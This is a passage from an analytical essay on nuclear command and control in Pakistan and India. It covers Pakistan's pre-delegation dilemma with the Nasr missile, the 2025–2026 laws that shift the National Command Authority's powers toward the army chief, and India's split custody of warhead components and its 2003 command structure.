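Storing warheads centrally works best when there is time to fetch them. In 2011 Pakistan introduced Nasr, a missile widely seen as its answer to Cold Start, India's plan for a quick, limited attack before Pakistan can mobilise. Nasr has a maximum range of only 60 to 70 kilometres, so it has to be close to the fighting. Tanks moving at 15 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in a little over four hours, leaving little time for a convoy to reach a storage site, load the warheads, drive to the front and find the right battery. The warheads therefore probably have to leave storage before the fighting reaches the missiles, and perhaps before it starts.

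At that point the battery's officers have custody of complete weapons within reach of an invading army. In this situation, Arceneaux's loyal field commander might fire on his own, with his position about to fall. He is also the most likely to lose contact with headquarters, because the enemy will be attacking communications.

Khan describes three options for the National Command Authority in such a crisis. It could send out complete weapons, with standing orders for their commanders to follow if communications fail. It could send out the components separately and join them at the front when ordered. Or it could leave everything in storage. He thinks Pakistan is very unlikely to rely on separate components, because a surprise attack could leave it with weapons that do not work when needed. Storage keeps the weapons under the tightest control but does little to deter a quick attack. That points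 towards complete weapons with standing orders, which he calls partial pre-delegation. He agrees with an earlier analyst that, with an Indian army advancing, the need for the weapons to work would probably outweigh the fear of their misuse.

Pakistan replies that the National Command Authority keeps central control of every weapon, including the short-range ones, in peace, crisis and war. Kidwai repeated this at Stanford University in 2015. Officials call Nasr a short-range strategic system and avoid the term "tactical weapon", which suggests that a general could use it in a battle. Khan defends Pakistan's position on technical grounds, arguing that the missiles would stay on Pakistani territory, where distances are short and several communication channels can back each other up, and that the crews would not have the codes until the leadership released them.

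A crew that loses contact before it receives the codes can't fire, and once it has them, central control is gone. More communication channels make this problem less likely but don't remove it. By Khan's own summary, officials have promised contingency plans for central control and for "organized pre-delegation", which is much weaker than the slogan of central control. The claim of central control is believable for peacetime and the start of a crisis, but it is least believable for the few hours in which Nasr is meant to be used.

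Sea-based missiles will make this problem more acute, because a submarine on patrol can't collect its warheads from a depot. Pakistan tested a naval cruise missile from a submerged platform in 2017. When Khan wrote, the navy had not decided whether its submarines would patrol continuously or stay near harbour.

### The chair passes to the prime minister

Under the 2000 announcement the chair belonged to the head of the government. Pakistan had prime ministers again from late 2002, so on a plain reading the prime minister should have taken over, but Khan writes that the president kept the chair while Musharraf was president. Rediff's *Musharraf takes charge of nuclear arsenal* (2007) described that December's ordinance as tightening his grip, though it mostly put into law what he was already doing. Musharraf had given up command of the army about two weeks earlier, parliament was dissolved,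 and the country was under a state of emergency that he lifted two days later. The ordinance made the president chairman and the prime minister vice-chairman, so that Musharraf would keep the nuclear post after leaving the army.

Elections in February 2008 brought in a civilian government, and Musharraf resigned in August under threat of impeachment. Asif Ali Zardari succeeded him as president and as chairman of the National Command Authority. In late November 2009, Zardari handed the chairmanship to his prime minister, Yousaf Raza Gilani. NTI cites a Wall Street Journal report of 30 November for the change, and a newspaper report from the following April for a meeting that Gilani held.

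Parliament then made the system permanent. The National Assembly passed the bill first, and the Senate followed on 25 February 2010, rejecting all seven amendments from the Jamaat-e-Islami, a religious party (Anis 2010, *Senate passes NCA, protection against women harassment bills*). Senators praised the government for making the prime minister chair. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Acts of the Parliament* dates the Act to 9 March 2010.

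Khan describes the Act as Musharraf's ordinance with amendments. He writes that the chairman could still delegate some or all of his powers to the chairman of the joint chiefs or the division's director general, and that the Act made the division the legal as well as the actual authority on all nuclear matters. An elected parliament had thus adopted a command system that army officers designed and a military ruler decreed, changing mainly the title of the person at its head.

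The prime minister was in a weak position as the new chairman of the National Command Authority. For nearly five months the president could still remove his government, until the Eighteenth Amendment, which took away the president's power to dismiss parliament, became law on 19 April 2010. Even afterwards, Khan writes, Zardari went on taking the national decisions as if the system were presidential, and the prime minister had no real political power until 2013. Zardari's departure from the Authority also reduced the number of civilians from six under the ordinance to five, equal to the number of officers, counting the director general.

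Nawaz Sharif left the command system alone after he returned as prime minister in June 2013, although he had a majority of his own and his party had campaigned on a promise to review it. He renamed the cabinet's defence committee and gave it the task of writing a national security policy, but that committee has nothing like the division's staff.

### Kidwai's fifteen years

Khalid Kidwai took charge of the division in December 1998, by Khan's dating, and ran it until December 2013. Sharif was prime minister at both dates, in his second and third terms. Kidwai retired from the army in 2007 but kept the job as a civilian. During those fifteen years Pakistan had eight prime ministers, including two caretakers, and three army chiefs.

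Kidwai's long tenure supports the view that the system is professional. He built the organisation, knew its people and kept it steady through the A.Q. Khan scandal, the violence of 2007 and 2008 and the return of elected government. Pakistan's neighbours would worry more if its head of nuclear security changed with every cabinet.

But the ordinance gave the chairman the power to appoint the director general, and Khan describes nothing in the Act that took it away. A prime minister who wanted real control over the arsenal could have started by choosing his own director general. Gilani and his successor, Raja Pervaiz Ashraf, kept Kidwai. They may have been satisfied with him, or they may have thought the choice was not theirs. We can't tell which from the record of who served when. When Kidwai left, another serving lieutenant general took his place.

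### Deciding or ratifying

Khan is the best source for the defence of this system, and he also supplies most of the case against it. In 2012 he wrote that Pakistan had never been in danger of losing control of its weapons, despite coups, dismissals and a president's death. He credits broad agreement on the bomb's importance and the existence of one capable institution to run it. The division also ended the rivalry between laboratories that had given A.Q. Khan his opportunity. In 2008, authority over the nuclear programme passed peacefully for the first time. As far as outsiders can see, this is a good record on the "never" half of the always/never dilemma for a country with Pakistan's politics.

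His 2019 essay gives a less flattering picture of the chairman. In most cases, he writes, the president or prime minister approves major policies that the division has prepared and the chairman of the joint chiefs has recommended. He finds it hard to believe that Sharif, with his long record of quarrels with the army, had complete command over sensitive nuclear matters. Parliament avoids the subject because it is sensitive.

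The Strategic Plans Division writes the papers, sets out the options, combines the intelligence, runs the communications, and then carries out whatever the committee approves. A prime minister who doubted a proposal would have trouble finding anyone else to ask, because the foreign ministry takes its nuclear advice from the division and the scientists work for the body that the division serves. Even if everyone were loyal, a prime minister chairing the committee could end up ratifying what he is given.

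The prime minister, as chairman, could still refuse what the generals propose, and that possibility may shape what they bring to him. No prime minister is publicly known to have done so. The meetings are secret, and the armed forces' press office issues the statements that follow them. In ordinary times, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a chairman agrees with the army or has no choice.

### The meeting of 10 May 2025

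Early on 10 May 2025, during the worst fighting between India and Pakistan since 1999, Pakistan attacked several Indian bases. The armed forces then said that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, according to The Daily Star's *Pakistan PM calls meeting of body that oversees nuclear arsenal*. Later that day the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the television channel ARY that no meeting had taken place and none was scheduled, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Pakistan minister denies nuclear body meeting after offensive launched on India* (2025). The Malaysian newspaper The Sun also quoted him as calling the nuclear option "a very distant possibility" that people should not even be discussing.

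The two statements can both be right only if someone called the meeting and then cancelled it. Asif was well placed to know, because the defence minister sits on the committee that would have met. If there was a meeting and nobody told him, that would be worse for civilian control than the other explanations.

The announcement may have been a signal, since foreign governments could be expected to notice it. Armed forces spokesmen had also announced a meeting of the National Command Authority in February 2019, after Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan. If so, the news mattered more than the meeting, and Pakistan withdrew the announcement once it had worked. Outlook Business' *Pakistan denies convening nuclear command authority meeting amid tensions with India*, which drew on the Indian news agency ANI, said more bluntly that Pakistan's leaders backed down under pressure after the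 American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, telephoned them. The calls did come before the denial, but the article contains no evidence that they caused it, and ANI had an interest in this account while India was at war with Pakistan.

The first word came from the military, but that is not especially significant, because its press office normally speaks for the National Command Authority. If the prime minister had called a meeting, the public would have heard about it this way. If he had not, then officers used the name of a civilian chairman to send a nuclear warning, and a civilian minister had to take it back on television. The published reports do not show which happened.

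Rubio's telephone calls are a smaller but clearer clue. To urge restraint on India he called its foreign minister, but for Pakistan he spoke to both the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, and the army chief, General Asim Munir.

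## Pakistan's new command laws of 2025 and 2026

Six months after Rubio's telephone calls, Pakistan's parliament wrote into law much of the standing that foreign governments already assumed Munir had. He was by then a field marshal, a five-star rank that no other serving officer held. The 27th Amendment to the constitution, which President Zardari signed on 13 November 2025, gave the army chief the additional post of Chief of Defence Forces, heading all three services.

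The amendment rewrote Article 243, which governs command of the armed forces. An online edition of *The Constitution of Pakistan* contains the wording in force until 2010, which gave the federal government "control and command" and had the president appoint a chairman of the joint chiefs as well as the service chiefs. The 2025 amendment abolished the chairmanship and created two new posts, Chief of Defence Forces and Commander of the National Strategic Command, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). The amendment also gave constitutional protections to five-star generals, of whom Pakistan has one.

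The chairman had never had as much power as the army chief. He commanded no army corps, and every chairman since 1997 had come from the army. But the Strategic Plans Division answered to him, so an army chief who wanted to direct the nuclear forces had to go through another four-star general with a separate appointment. No chairman is publicly known to have used that position to resist an army chief.

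### The Army Act of November 2025

The details are in the *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025), which amends the army's basic statute and received the president's assent on 14 November, the day it was published. Section 8G abolished the chairman's office from 27 November. Section 8D lets the prime minister appoint the Commander of the National Strategic Command for three years, from among the army's generals and on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister can reject the army chief's nominee but cannot, under this section, appoint anyone the army chief has not recommended.

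He can't choose an admiral or an air marshal either, although the navy and air force both have nuclear delivery units. At the same time, an amending act published by the National Assembly of Pakistan removed the chairmanship from air force law, which ended another way an air force officer might have risen to the top.

Section 8E allows the prime minister to reappoint the Commander or extend his term, again on the army chief's recommendation, and forbids any court to question these decisions "on any ground whatsoever". Section 8F exempts the Commander, while he holds the post, from the rules on retirement age, length of service and removal that apply to other generals. The Act contains no other procedure for removing him. The prime minister sets the terms of the appointment and could perhaps include a removal procedure, but those terms are not part of the published law.

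The Act does not specify the Commander's duties, the units under him or his relation to the Strategic Plans Division. The federal government is to determine the duties of the Chief of Defence Forces, including "multi-domain integration", the military's phrase for making land, sea, air and cyber forces fight together.

The Act also restarted Munir's five-year term as army chief from the date the government notified him as Chief of Defence Forces, according to The News' *27th Constitutional Amendment gets presidential assent* (2025). Aaj News' *NA passes Army Act amendment, COAS set to become first CDF* (2025) gave the starting date as 27 November, but he was not appointed until 4 December, so his term runs to December 2030.

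Between 27 November and 4 December, Pakistan had neither a chairman of the joint chiefs nor a Chief of Defence Forces. The National Command Authority's statute continued to assign a seat and powers to the abolished post of chairman until the following August. The published laws do not show who exercised those powers in the meantime.

### General Raza's appointment

The Commander's post was vacant for almost eight months. On 24 July 2026, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif promoted Lieutenant General Aamer Raza to four-star general and appointed him Commander. The promotion was necessary because section 8D restricts the post to full generals.

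Raza had been Chief of the General Staff, the senior staff officer at army headquarters, where he worked directly for Munir. The reports of his appointment mention no earlier service in the Strategic Plans Division, which Kidwai had built, or in the units that would deliver nuclear weapons.

As an outsider, Raza might see the division with fresher eyes than an officer it had trained. But he would also depend heavily on the division for information, and on Munir for his next term. This dependence seems to matter more, because he got the post on Munir's recommendation and would need it again to stay.

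The Indian news agency PTI, in ETV Bharat's *Pakistan's National Assembly Passes 2 Bills Related To Military, Nuclear Command Structure* (2026), calls him the first Commander and says the post "oversees the operational integration" of the strategic forces. In Pakistani official usage, "strategic" usually means nuclear. Integration could mean anything from planning joint exercises to commanding every missile regiment, and the law does not specify which.

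### One afternoon in August

On 20 August 2026 the government completed the structure with two more bills, one creating a Defence Forces Headquarters under Munir and the other amending the National Command Authority Act of 2010. The cabinet approved both bills and the National Assembly and the Senate passed them that same day, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). News Makers' *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026* (2026) also reports the Senate's vote.

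According to the official record, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Bulletin No. 4 of the Assembly* (2026), the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, introduced both bills from a supplementary agenda, and the house suspended one of its rules to take them up at once. Three people spoke on the nuclear bill. The leader of the opposition, Mehmood Khan Achakzai, spoke for five minutes, the law minister, Azam Nazeer Tarar, for five minutes over two turns, and Bilawal Bhutto Zardari for two minutes. The opposition then walked out. The bulletin lists no speakers on the Defence Forces bill.

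Achakzai asked for two or three days to read the bills, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026). When another opposition member, Aliya Kamran, complained that her side had received no copies, Tarar said the texts were on members' tablets and told them to "learn to make use of technology". The Pakistan Peoples Party, which supports the government, also objected to how the bills had reached the house, Arab News (2026) reported. Tarar described the legislation as technical and said that the parliamentary leaders had been consulted.

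Both bills still needed the president's assent. The texts that the Assembly published are marked as passed by the house but don't record that assent, so they are called bills here. Both would apply retroactively, the Defence Forces bill from 13 November 2025 and the nuclear amendment from 27 November. Musharraf's 2007 ordinance was also retroactive, as was The Gazette of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2016* (2016), whose provisions count as having been part of the 2010 Act from the start.

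### The nuclear amendment

The National Assembly of Pakistan's bill, the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), makes only two substantive changes. The main one replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs, wherever the 2010 Act mentions him, with the "Chief of the Army Staff concurrently the Chief of the Defense Forces". The other adds the Commander of the National Strategic Command as a member of the Authority. Their effect depends on the role the 2010 Act gave the chairman.

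The fullest account of that is a newspaper report from the week after the Assembly passed the original bill. The Asian Defence, a blog, reprinted it as *Pakistani President Pushed Away from NCA's Chairmanship* (2010), and Rediff carried the same report as *Zardari's nuke remote control to be snatched?* (2010), so the two count as one source. The report quotes several clauses in full. They probably became law as quoted, because the Senate rejected every amendment to the bill. Feroz Khan's summary of the Act also agrees with them on delegation.

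Under those clauses, all powers belong to the National Command Authority, and the prime minister exercises them on its behalf as chairman. He may delegate any of them, in consultation with the Authority and within limits he sets, to the chairman of the joint chiefs and the director general of the Strategic Plans Division. These officers may pass the powers on to any of the Authority's employees. The Act narrowed the open-ended delegation in Musharraf's ordinance to these two officers.

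The director general had to be a serving lieutenant general, whom the prime minister would appoint on the recommendation of the chairman of the joint chiefs. The ordinance had required no such recommendation. After 2010, a prime minister therefore needed the chairman's agreement to put his own choice at the head of the division, which may be partly why Gilani and Ashraf kept Kidwai.

The 2026 substitution makes Munir one of two people to whom the prime minister can delegate nuclear powers. The other is the director general, whom the prime minister can now appoint only on Munir's recommendation.

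The amendment keeps the balance of five civilians and five officers. The 2010 Act gave seats to the chairman of the joint chiefs and the three service chiefs, according to The Nation's *Senate passes NCA, women harassment bills* (2010). Replacing the chairman with the army chief would have given the army chief two seats, so the bill deletes one clause, evidently the one that gave him a seat as army chief, and the Commander takes the vacant seat. But two of the officers who sit with Munir now hold posts that can be filled only on his recommendation.

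Neither the 2010 clauses nor the 2026 bill names a deputy chairman, because in 2010 parliament replaced the ordinance's clause on a vice-chairman with the clause on delegation. If the two committees of 2000 still work as they did, Munir has presumably taken over from the chairman of the joint chiefs as deputy chairman of the committee that oversees development.

This gap matters most if an attack on Islamabad kills the prime minister. The published law has no line of succession for the chair. It provides only for delegation in advance, and if the prime minister has delegated the powers, Munir, the director general or both hold them.

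### The Defence Forces bill

The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* sets out Munir's wider powers. He has "operational command and control of the Armed Forces", for which he is responsible to the federal government. He is also the prime minister's principal military adviser and has the powers necessary to oversee all matters with "joint, tri-services and strategic implications".

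The official statement of reasons calls the fighting of May 2025 a "textbook demonstration" of cooperation between the services. That is a strange argument for the bill, because the services fought under the old structure.

Section 4 lets the Chief of Defence Forces retire, discharge or retain anyone subject to military law, except officers appointed under Article 243. The journalist Aamir Abbasi writes in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* that some decisions would need the prime minister's approval. The bill contains no such condition, though the government could add one through its power to make rules.

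The exception for Article 243 protects the heads of the navy and the air force, but apparently not the director general of the Strategic Plans Division, a lieutenant general appointed under a different law. Munir could apparently retire him from the army. He might keep his job, since the 2010 clauses let a director general stay on after retirement to finish assigned projects, but few officers in that position would feel secure.

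Raza's position is less clear. Arab News lists only the three service chiefs as appointed under Article 243, while The Express Tribune attributes the Commander's post to the amendment that rewrote the article. Munir can't dismiss him if the article covers his appointment. Otherwise, section 4 appears to conflict with the Army Act, which exempts the Commander from the ordinary rules on removal, but the Defence Forces bill overrides that act.

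### What moved among the five powers

The warheads remain in the custody of the Strategic Plans Division. No text transfers them, and neither August bill mentions storage, guards or codes. Money for the National Command Authority still goes through the division under the 2016 amendment, which the new laws left alone. But the division used to answer to the chairman of the joint chiefs, a post that no longer exists, and the chairman's role under the Act has passed to Munir.

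The missiles, aircraft and submarines remain with the services, as far as the laws show. Separately from these laws, Shehbaz Sharif announced an Army Rocket Force Command for conventionally armed missiles in August 2025, in response to the fighting that May. It is separate from the nuclear forces and gives the army a way to strike deep into India without using the division's weapons. That could keep a war conventional for longer. It could also make a conflict harder to interpret, since India would have to judge quickly which force any Pakistani missiles moving in a crisis belonged to. Munir heads the rocket force as army chief and, on the plain reading of the new law, the nuclear forces as Chief of Defence Forces.

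On paper, operational command changed the most. Whether the National Command Authority or the chairman of the joint chiefs held it before, the Defence Forces bill gives Munir operational command of all the armed forces. The bill makes no exception for the nuclear units, which belong to the three services.

The two laws appear to conflict over who commands the nuclear units. The 2010 bill, as The Asian Defence quotes it, gave the National Command Authority "complete command and control over all nuclear and space-related technologies, systems and matters". Under section 2 of the Defence Forces bill, the Defence Forces bill prevails over any inconsistent law. Read literally, this would put Munir's command over the nuclear units above the Authority's. But section 2 specifically names the laws on the army, navy, air force and military cantonments, and does not name the National Command Authority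 Act. Parliament also amended the nuclear law the same afternoon, which would have been pointless if it meant to displace it. A court would probably try to give effect to both laws, with the Authority deciding and Munir carrying out its decisions. The president can remove inconsistencies by order, so the question may never reach a court.

The four laws did not transfer the authority to use nuclear weapons. The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority and exercises its powers, and none of the laws lets Munir order a nuclear strike on his own authority. The prime minister could now delegate that power to him, whereas the 2010 Act had made the chairman of the joint chiefs eligible.

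The power to appoint changed more than any other in its effects, though not in its wording. Before November 2025, the chairman of the joint chiefs, who was not also the army chief, recommended the head of the division. Munir now recommends both the head of the division and the Commander, and he can end the careers of most officers below them. The prime minister still formally makes the appointments and can refuse a recommendation.

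### One officer or a technical change

Critics and defenders of the laws mostly don't address each other's arguments. In *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan's New Defence Laws*, published by an Afghan news agency, Rickenstorf (2026) argues that the laws have strengthened Munir's authority over both the armed forces and the strategic command. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) went further and wrote that they lock in his dominance "for the next decade and beyond". Critics commonly make the stronger claim that control of the bomb has passed to a single officer.

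Pakistan's government replies that the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. His office described the August amendments as "a necessary process" after the constitutional change, and the official statement attached to the bill calls them consequential.

Munir's present term ends in 2030 and another would need the civilian government's approval, so the laws do not guarantee him a decade in command. The claim that he controls the bomb is wrong about the authority to use it, which stays with the prime minister on every published reading of the laws. The claim is closer to the truth about the people in the system, because everyone in uniform who might handle a nuclear order below the prime minister now answers to Munir, holds a post on his recommendation or can lose a commission at his discretion. The clear exceptions are the naval and air chiefs.

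Parliament gave the chairman's powers to the army chief, who already had far more power than the chairman, after discussing the change for twelve minutes. The drafting can fairly be called "technical", because the decision to abolish the chairman's post had been made in November 2025 and the nuclear statute had to name someone in his place. But parliament could have named the defence minister, or kept a separate officer as the prime minister's nuclear adviser.

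A more serious defence of the laws is that they changed little because the military already held the power to decide. When Zardari handed the chair to Gilani in 2009, the American analyst Michael Krepon wrote that, whichever civilian held it, "the decision making power rests in uniform" until Pakistan's politics changed. If he was right, the prime minister had little real control to lose in 2025, and the laws mainly rearranged power among generals.

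Krepon's point is persuasive for ordinary years but weaker for emergencies. Before the new laws, a prime minister who doubted the army chief's advice in a crisis like that of May 2025 could at least have asked the chairman of the joint chiefs, whose staff ran the nuclear secretariat, though he might have received the same answer. The army chief is now by law the prime minister's principal military adviser, and the head of the secretariat and the Commander both hold posts that depend on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister can still refuse to sign an order or an appointment, but Shehbaz Sharif signed Raza's appointment in July 2026.

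## India's division of warheads between scientists and soldiers

When India declared itself a nuclear power in May 1998, its armed forces held the aircraft and missiles for delivering nuclear warheads, but not the warheads themselves. Civilian scientists had built the warheads and kept them in parts. The Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, which came from its Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a network of laboratories under the defence ministry, held the rest of each warhead, including the explosives and electronics that set off the core.

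The government keeps such details secret, so this account comes from researchers. In *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India*, Ramana and Borja (2019) draw on Gaurav Kampani, a political scientist who interviewed officials and retired officers, and Ashley Tellis, an American analyst. They describe this as the historical arrangement and are less sure that it still holds.

### The 1974 test

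Each organisation seems to have kept the part it knew how to make. Scientists at the Bhabha centre produced the plutonium for the device that India exploded in the Rajasthan desert in May 1974, and a DRDO laboratory made the explosive charges that compressed it. Army engineers dug the shaft. The government called the explosion peaceful, so it had no weapon to assign to any of the armed services.

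In *The Effects of Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons on Civil-Military Relations in India*, Ray (2009) blames politicians only in part for keeping soldiers out of India's nuclear program. India's leaders saw nuclear weapons as political symbols and as morally repugnant. Vijay Oberoi, a former vice-chief of the army whom she quotes, believed that politicians still saw the army as an instrument of British rule. But Ray finds no evidence that officers made a strong case for the bomb before 1974. The bomb would have required them to work out who controlled it, what to target and how it changed conventional warfare, and their experience was with much simpler equipment.

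Pakistan's progress in the 1980s slowly changed minds on both sides. The prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, did not authorise building deliverable weapons until the spring of 1989, according to Kampani's later book, *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*. A crisis over Kashmir broke out the following winter, and the Indian government took a remark by Pakistan's foreign minister as a veiled nuclear threat. The scientists had still not shown their prototype to the air force, which would have had to drop it.

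### What secrecy did to readiness

According to *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey* (Kampani, 2014), India could not reliably deliver a nuclear weapon until 1994–95, and its leaders did not make the weapons militarily operational until 1999. Kampani attributes the delay to secrecy. India's leaders feared that the United States would press them to give up the programme and, in the early 1990s, that it would block International Monetary Fund support for India's fragile economy. A few scientists and civil servants therefore ran the work by word of mouth. Some wrote plans in pencil so that their own staff would not see them, and destroyed the papers after the meeting.

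The blog post *When, exactly, did India get a nuclear weapon?* (Strategic Study India, 2014) reprints long extracts from Kampani's article on how this affected the air force. In the early 1980s DRDO engineers tried the Jaguar, a strike aircraft bought from Britain, but it sat too low to carry the bomb's container. They moved on to the French Mirage 2000, then developed a bomb that was too long for it. The bomb's length and weight upset the aircraft's balance, especially when the nose lifted at take-off. A senior officer told Kampani that a skilled pilot could have managed it, "but not just any pilot".

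The engineers also had to connect the bomb to the Mirage's computers without the manufacturer's source codes. They worried that the bomb's electromagnetic pulse would disable the electronics that kept the aircraft flying. Until 1994 they worked with one modified Mirage and one test pilot. Air force planners assumed that a pilot sent on a nuclear mission would probably not return.

The air force could have helped, since it had rewritten the Jaguar's source codes itself over about five years (Kampani 2014, *Author's Response to H-Diplo*), but nobody asked it to evaluate the Mirage for nuclear missions.

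Kampani estimates that India could drop a nuclear bomb from an aircraft by some time in 1995, but it still lacked most of what a nuclear force needs. Before 1999 the air force did not know who held the codes for arming the bombs or how the codes would be used during a mission. The weapons had no permissive action links, and officers assumed that the pilot would arm the bomb at a set point in the flight. The air force and the scientists never rehearsed this. In the summer of 1999, as the government secretly prepared for all-out war over Kargil, only four people at Air Headquarters knew about the programme, including the air chief and his deputy. A defence official told Kampani that the air force had no idea what types of weapon existed, how many there were, or what it was supposed to do with them.

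Plans in case the prime minister died were just as thin. Officials told Kampani that power would pass to the Cabinet Committee on Security, a small group of senior ministers. If Delhi was destroyed, state governors and senior state civil servants would take over, and the armed forces would serve under whatever civilian authority they formed. But nobody had briefed the ministers, governors or civil servants. New prime ministers received a short oral briefing, but at least three in the 1990s seemed so uninterested that officials briefed their principal secretaries instead.

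V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of DRDO, gave the Harvard scholar Stephen Rosen a different account, which Ramana and Borja quote. He said that if Delhi went up in a mushroom cloud, a certain theatre commander would go to a safe, open a book and follow it step by step from the first page. This is hard to reconcile with what Kampani heard, which was that officials avoided making written plans of this kind and that the general would wait for governors rather than act on his own. Either the plan changed over the years or there was no settled one.

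An official at the centre of the programme had little sympathy for the officers' grievance. He told Kampani that the service chiefs were trustworthy but that nobody could vouch for their staff or their drivers. The defence minister did not know either, he said, so he saw no reason why the chiefs should. Kampani takes this as evidence that secrecy, rather than distrust of soldiers, slowed India down. He adds that once the 1998 tests ended the need for secrecy, civilian leaders brought the military into nuclear planning with little hesitation.

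South Asian Voices' *Article Review* objects that a country as large as India must have had several reasons for delay, including scarce money and the foreign sanctions that followed the 1974 test. The reviewer adds that anonymous interviews are very hard to verify. Kampani answers that Indian governments had always funded these laboratories generously and that sanctions did not stop France from selling India the Mirages. His only defence of the interviews is that no better source exists, because India has stopped declassifying even routine defence records from the late 1950s onward. Retired air force officers also had a motive to blame the scientists. Still, the story of a bomb that did not fit its aircraft is specific, and it is consistent with a programme in which the designers and the users weren't talking.

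India's experience in the 1990s is weaker evidence against civilian custody than it is often taken to be. The air force needed to know the bomb's length and weight, and the scientists could have told it both without handing over any cores. Pakistan had the opposite arrangement, with the records at army headquarters from 1993, yet Salik found in early 1998 that it had no working command system either. Both countries were hiding their programmes from the United States, and both neglected the people who would have to use the weapons.

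### The order of 4 January 2003

After the tests, the government could organise openly, and in November 1998 it created a National Security Council and the post of National Security Adviser. An advisory board of outside experts published a draft nuclear doctrine in August 1999, soon after the Kargil war. The government treated the draft as one contribution among several and took more than three years to announce a formal structure.

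The Cabinet Committee on Security approved that structure on 4 January 2003, and the Prime Minister's Office (2003) issued a short statement. It confirmed that India would not use nuclear weapons first, but kept the option of using them in response to a major biological or chemical attack. Retaliation for a nuclear strike would be "massive". A Nuclear Command Authority would have two councils. The Political Council, under the prime minister, is the only body that can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, under the National Security Adviser, gives the politicians what they need to make decisions and carries out their directives.

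The committee also approved the appointment of a commander-in-chief for a new Strategic Forces Command, "to manage and administer all Strategic Forces", and arrangements for alternate chains of command "in all eventualities".

The statement did not list the councils' members. Shyam Saran, a former foreign secretary who headed the advisory board, identified some of them in a 2013 speech quoted by Ramana and Borja. The Political Council consists of the ministers on the Cabinet Committee on Security, including those for defence, home and external affairs. The three service chiefs and the commander of the Strategic Forces Command sit on the Executive Council. No officer therefore sits on the Political Council, where ministers decide on nuclear use, whereas in Pakistan generals and ministers sit on the same committee.

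The official wording on who can order the use of nuclear weapons has changed. The 1999 draft, which Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine* reproduces, placed the authority "in the person of the Prime Minister of India, or the designated successor(s)". The 2003 statement gave it to the Political Council. Under the armed forces' Joint Doctrine of 2017, only the council can decide nuclear questions, but the final decision to use the weapons rests solely with the prime minister. A council that has to agree could restrain a rash prime minister, but after an attack on the capital it would be harder to assemble a council than to reach one leader.

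Outsiders know least about the alternate chains of command. Boyd reported at the time, in *India Establishes Formal Nuclear Command Structure*, that it was unclear whether these chains were civilian or military, or even whether the main structure was new or only newly public. Saran said ten years later that an alternate authority would take over if the established one could not function, but he did not say who belonged to it. India has good reason to keep the names secret, since an enemy who knew them would try to kill those people too. But the secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether civilian control would survive the deaths of the civilian leaders.

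The timing suggests that the announcement was partly aimed at Pakistan. Frontline's *The nuclear button* reports that it came during a dispute over Musharraf's claim that the threat of "unconventional" tactics had stopped India from attacking the year before. Indian officials took this claim as a nuclear threat. Joseph's *India sets up Strategic Forces Command* (2003) notes that the decision followed "much procrastination".

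The new command brought the armed forces into nuclear planning through an organisation with its own commander and staff. According to Indian Defence Review, it has operational control of the nuclear forces, including aircraft that also have conventional missions, while each service still administers its own units. The command also runs the main and alternative command posts and deals with the atomic scientists and DRDO. According to the Joint Doctrine, experts from both scientific organisations serve in the command.

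The Joint Doctrine also says the command controls "all of India's nuclear warheads and delivery systems". This could mean that the warheads had passed to the armed forces by 2017, or that the command directs the units that would use the warheads while the scientists keep custody of them. The command includes scientists, which makes the second reading more likely, at least for the older weapons.

### Bringing the parts together

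If a Pakistani nuclear weapon destroyed an Indian brigade that had crossed the border, India's doctrine would call for retaliation, because it covers attacks on Indian forces anywhere. The Executive Council would collect the reports and give advice, the Political Council would meet, and the prime minister would decide. The National Security Adviser would then pass the directive to the Strategic Forces Command, which would have to reach three groups of people.

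If all the weapons are still in peacetime storage, the Department of Atomic Energy has to release the cores, DRDO has to release the firing assemblies, and the missile regiments and air squadrons have to ready their launchers. Like any de-mated weapon, each then has to be moved by convoy and assembled before a crew can fire it.

The government has not published the procedure, so most of the physical sequence is inferred from who holds what. Saran said that a two-person rule governs access to the weapons and their delivery systems. *India Today* reported in July 1998 that the government planned to send agreed codes over several separate channels so that the unit concerned would know the order was genuine. Indian Defence Review writes that each service guards the equipment it holds, and that the Defence Security Corps, a force made up largely of former soldiers, guards the rest. Men with military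 training therefore stand guard outside the scientists' stores, much as Pakistani soldiers did outside A.Q. Khan's laboratory in the 1980s.

No official source gives a time for this. The best indication comes from Admiral Arun Prakash, who headed the navy and chaired the Chiefs of Staff Committee until 2006. In *India's Nuclear Deterrent*, Prakash (2014) writes that Indian politicians trust the theory that certain retaliation deters attack, even if it takes "hours or days". The 1999 draft had asked for more, including forces capable of a "rapid punitive response".

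India could begin this sequence before a nuclear explosion. The 2003 statement referred to "various stages of alert and launch", and Menon (2019) writes in *India's Nuclear Journey Post Kargil* that the Political Council can put nuclear weapons on alert before or during a conflict. A government that expected a nuclear attack could have the parts joined days ahead and then retaliate much faster. But cores, assemblies and launchers would no longer be kept apart, and military units would have complete weapons. India would then depend on codes, the two-person rule and the presence of scientists, as Pakistan depends on codes once its short-range missiles leave for the front.

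An Indian prime minister has to choose when to give up the safeguard of keeping warheads in parts. If he orders the parts joined early, Pakistan may see the convoys and conclude that India means to strike first, despite its no-first-use doctrine. If he waits, an attack may come while the parts are still in storage.

### Orders through the National Security Adviser

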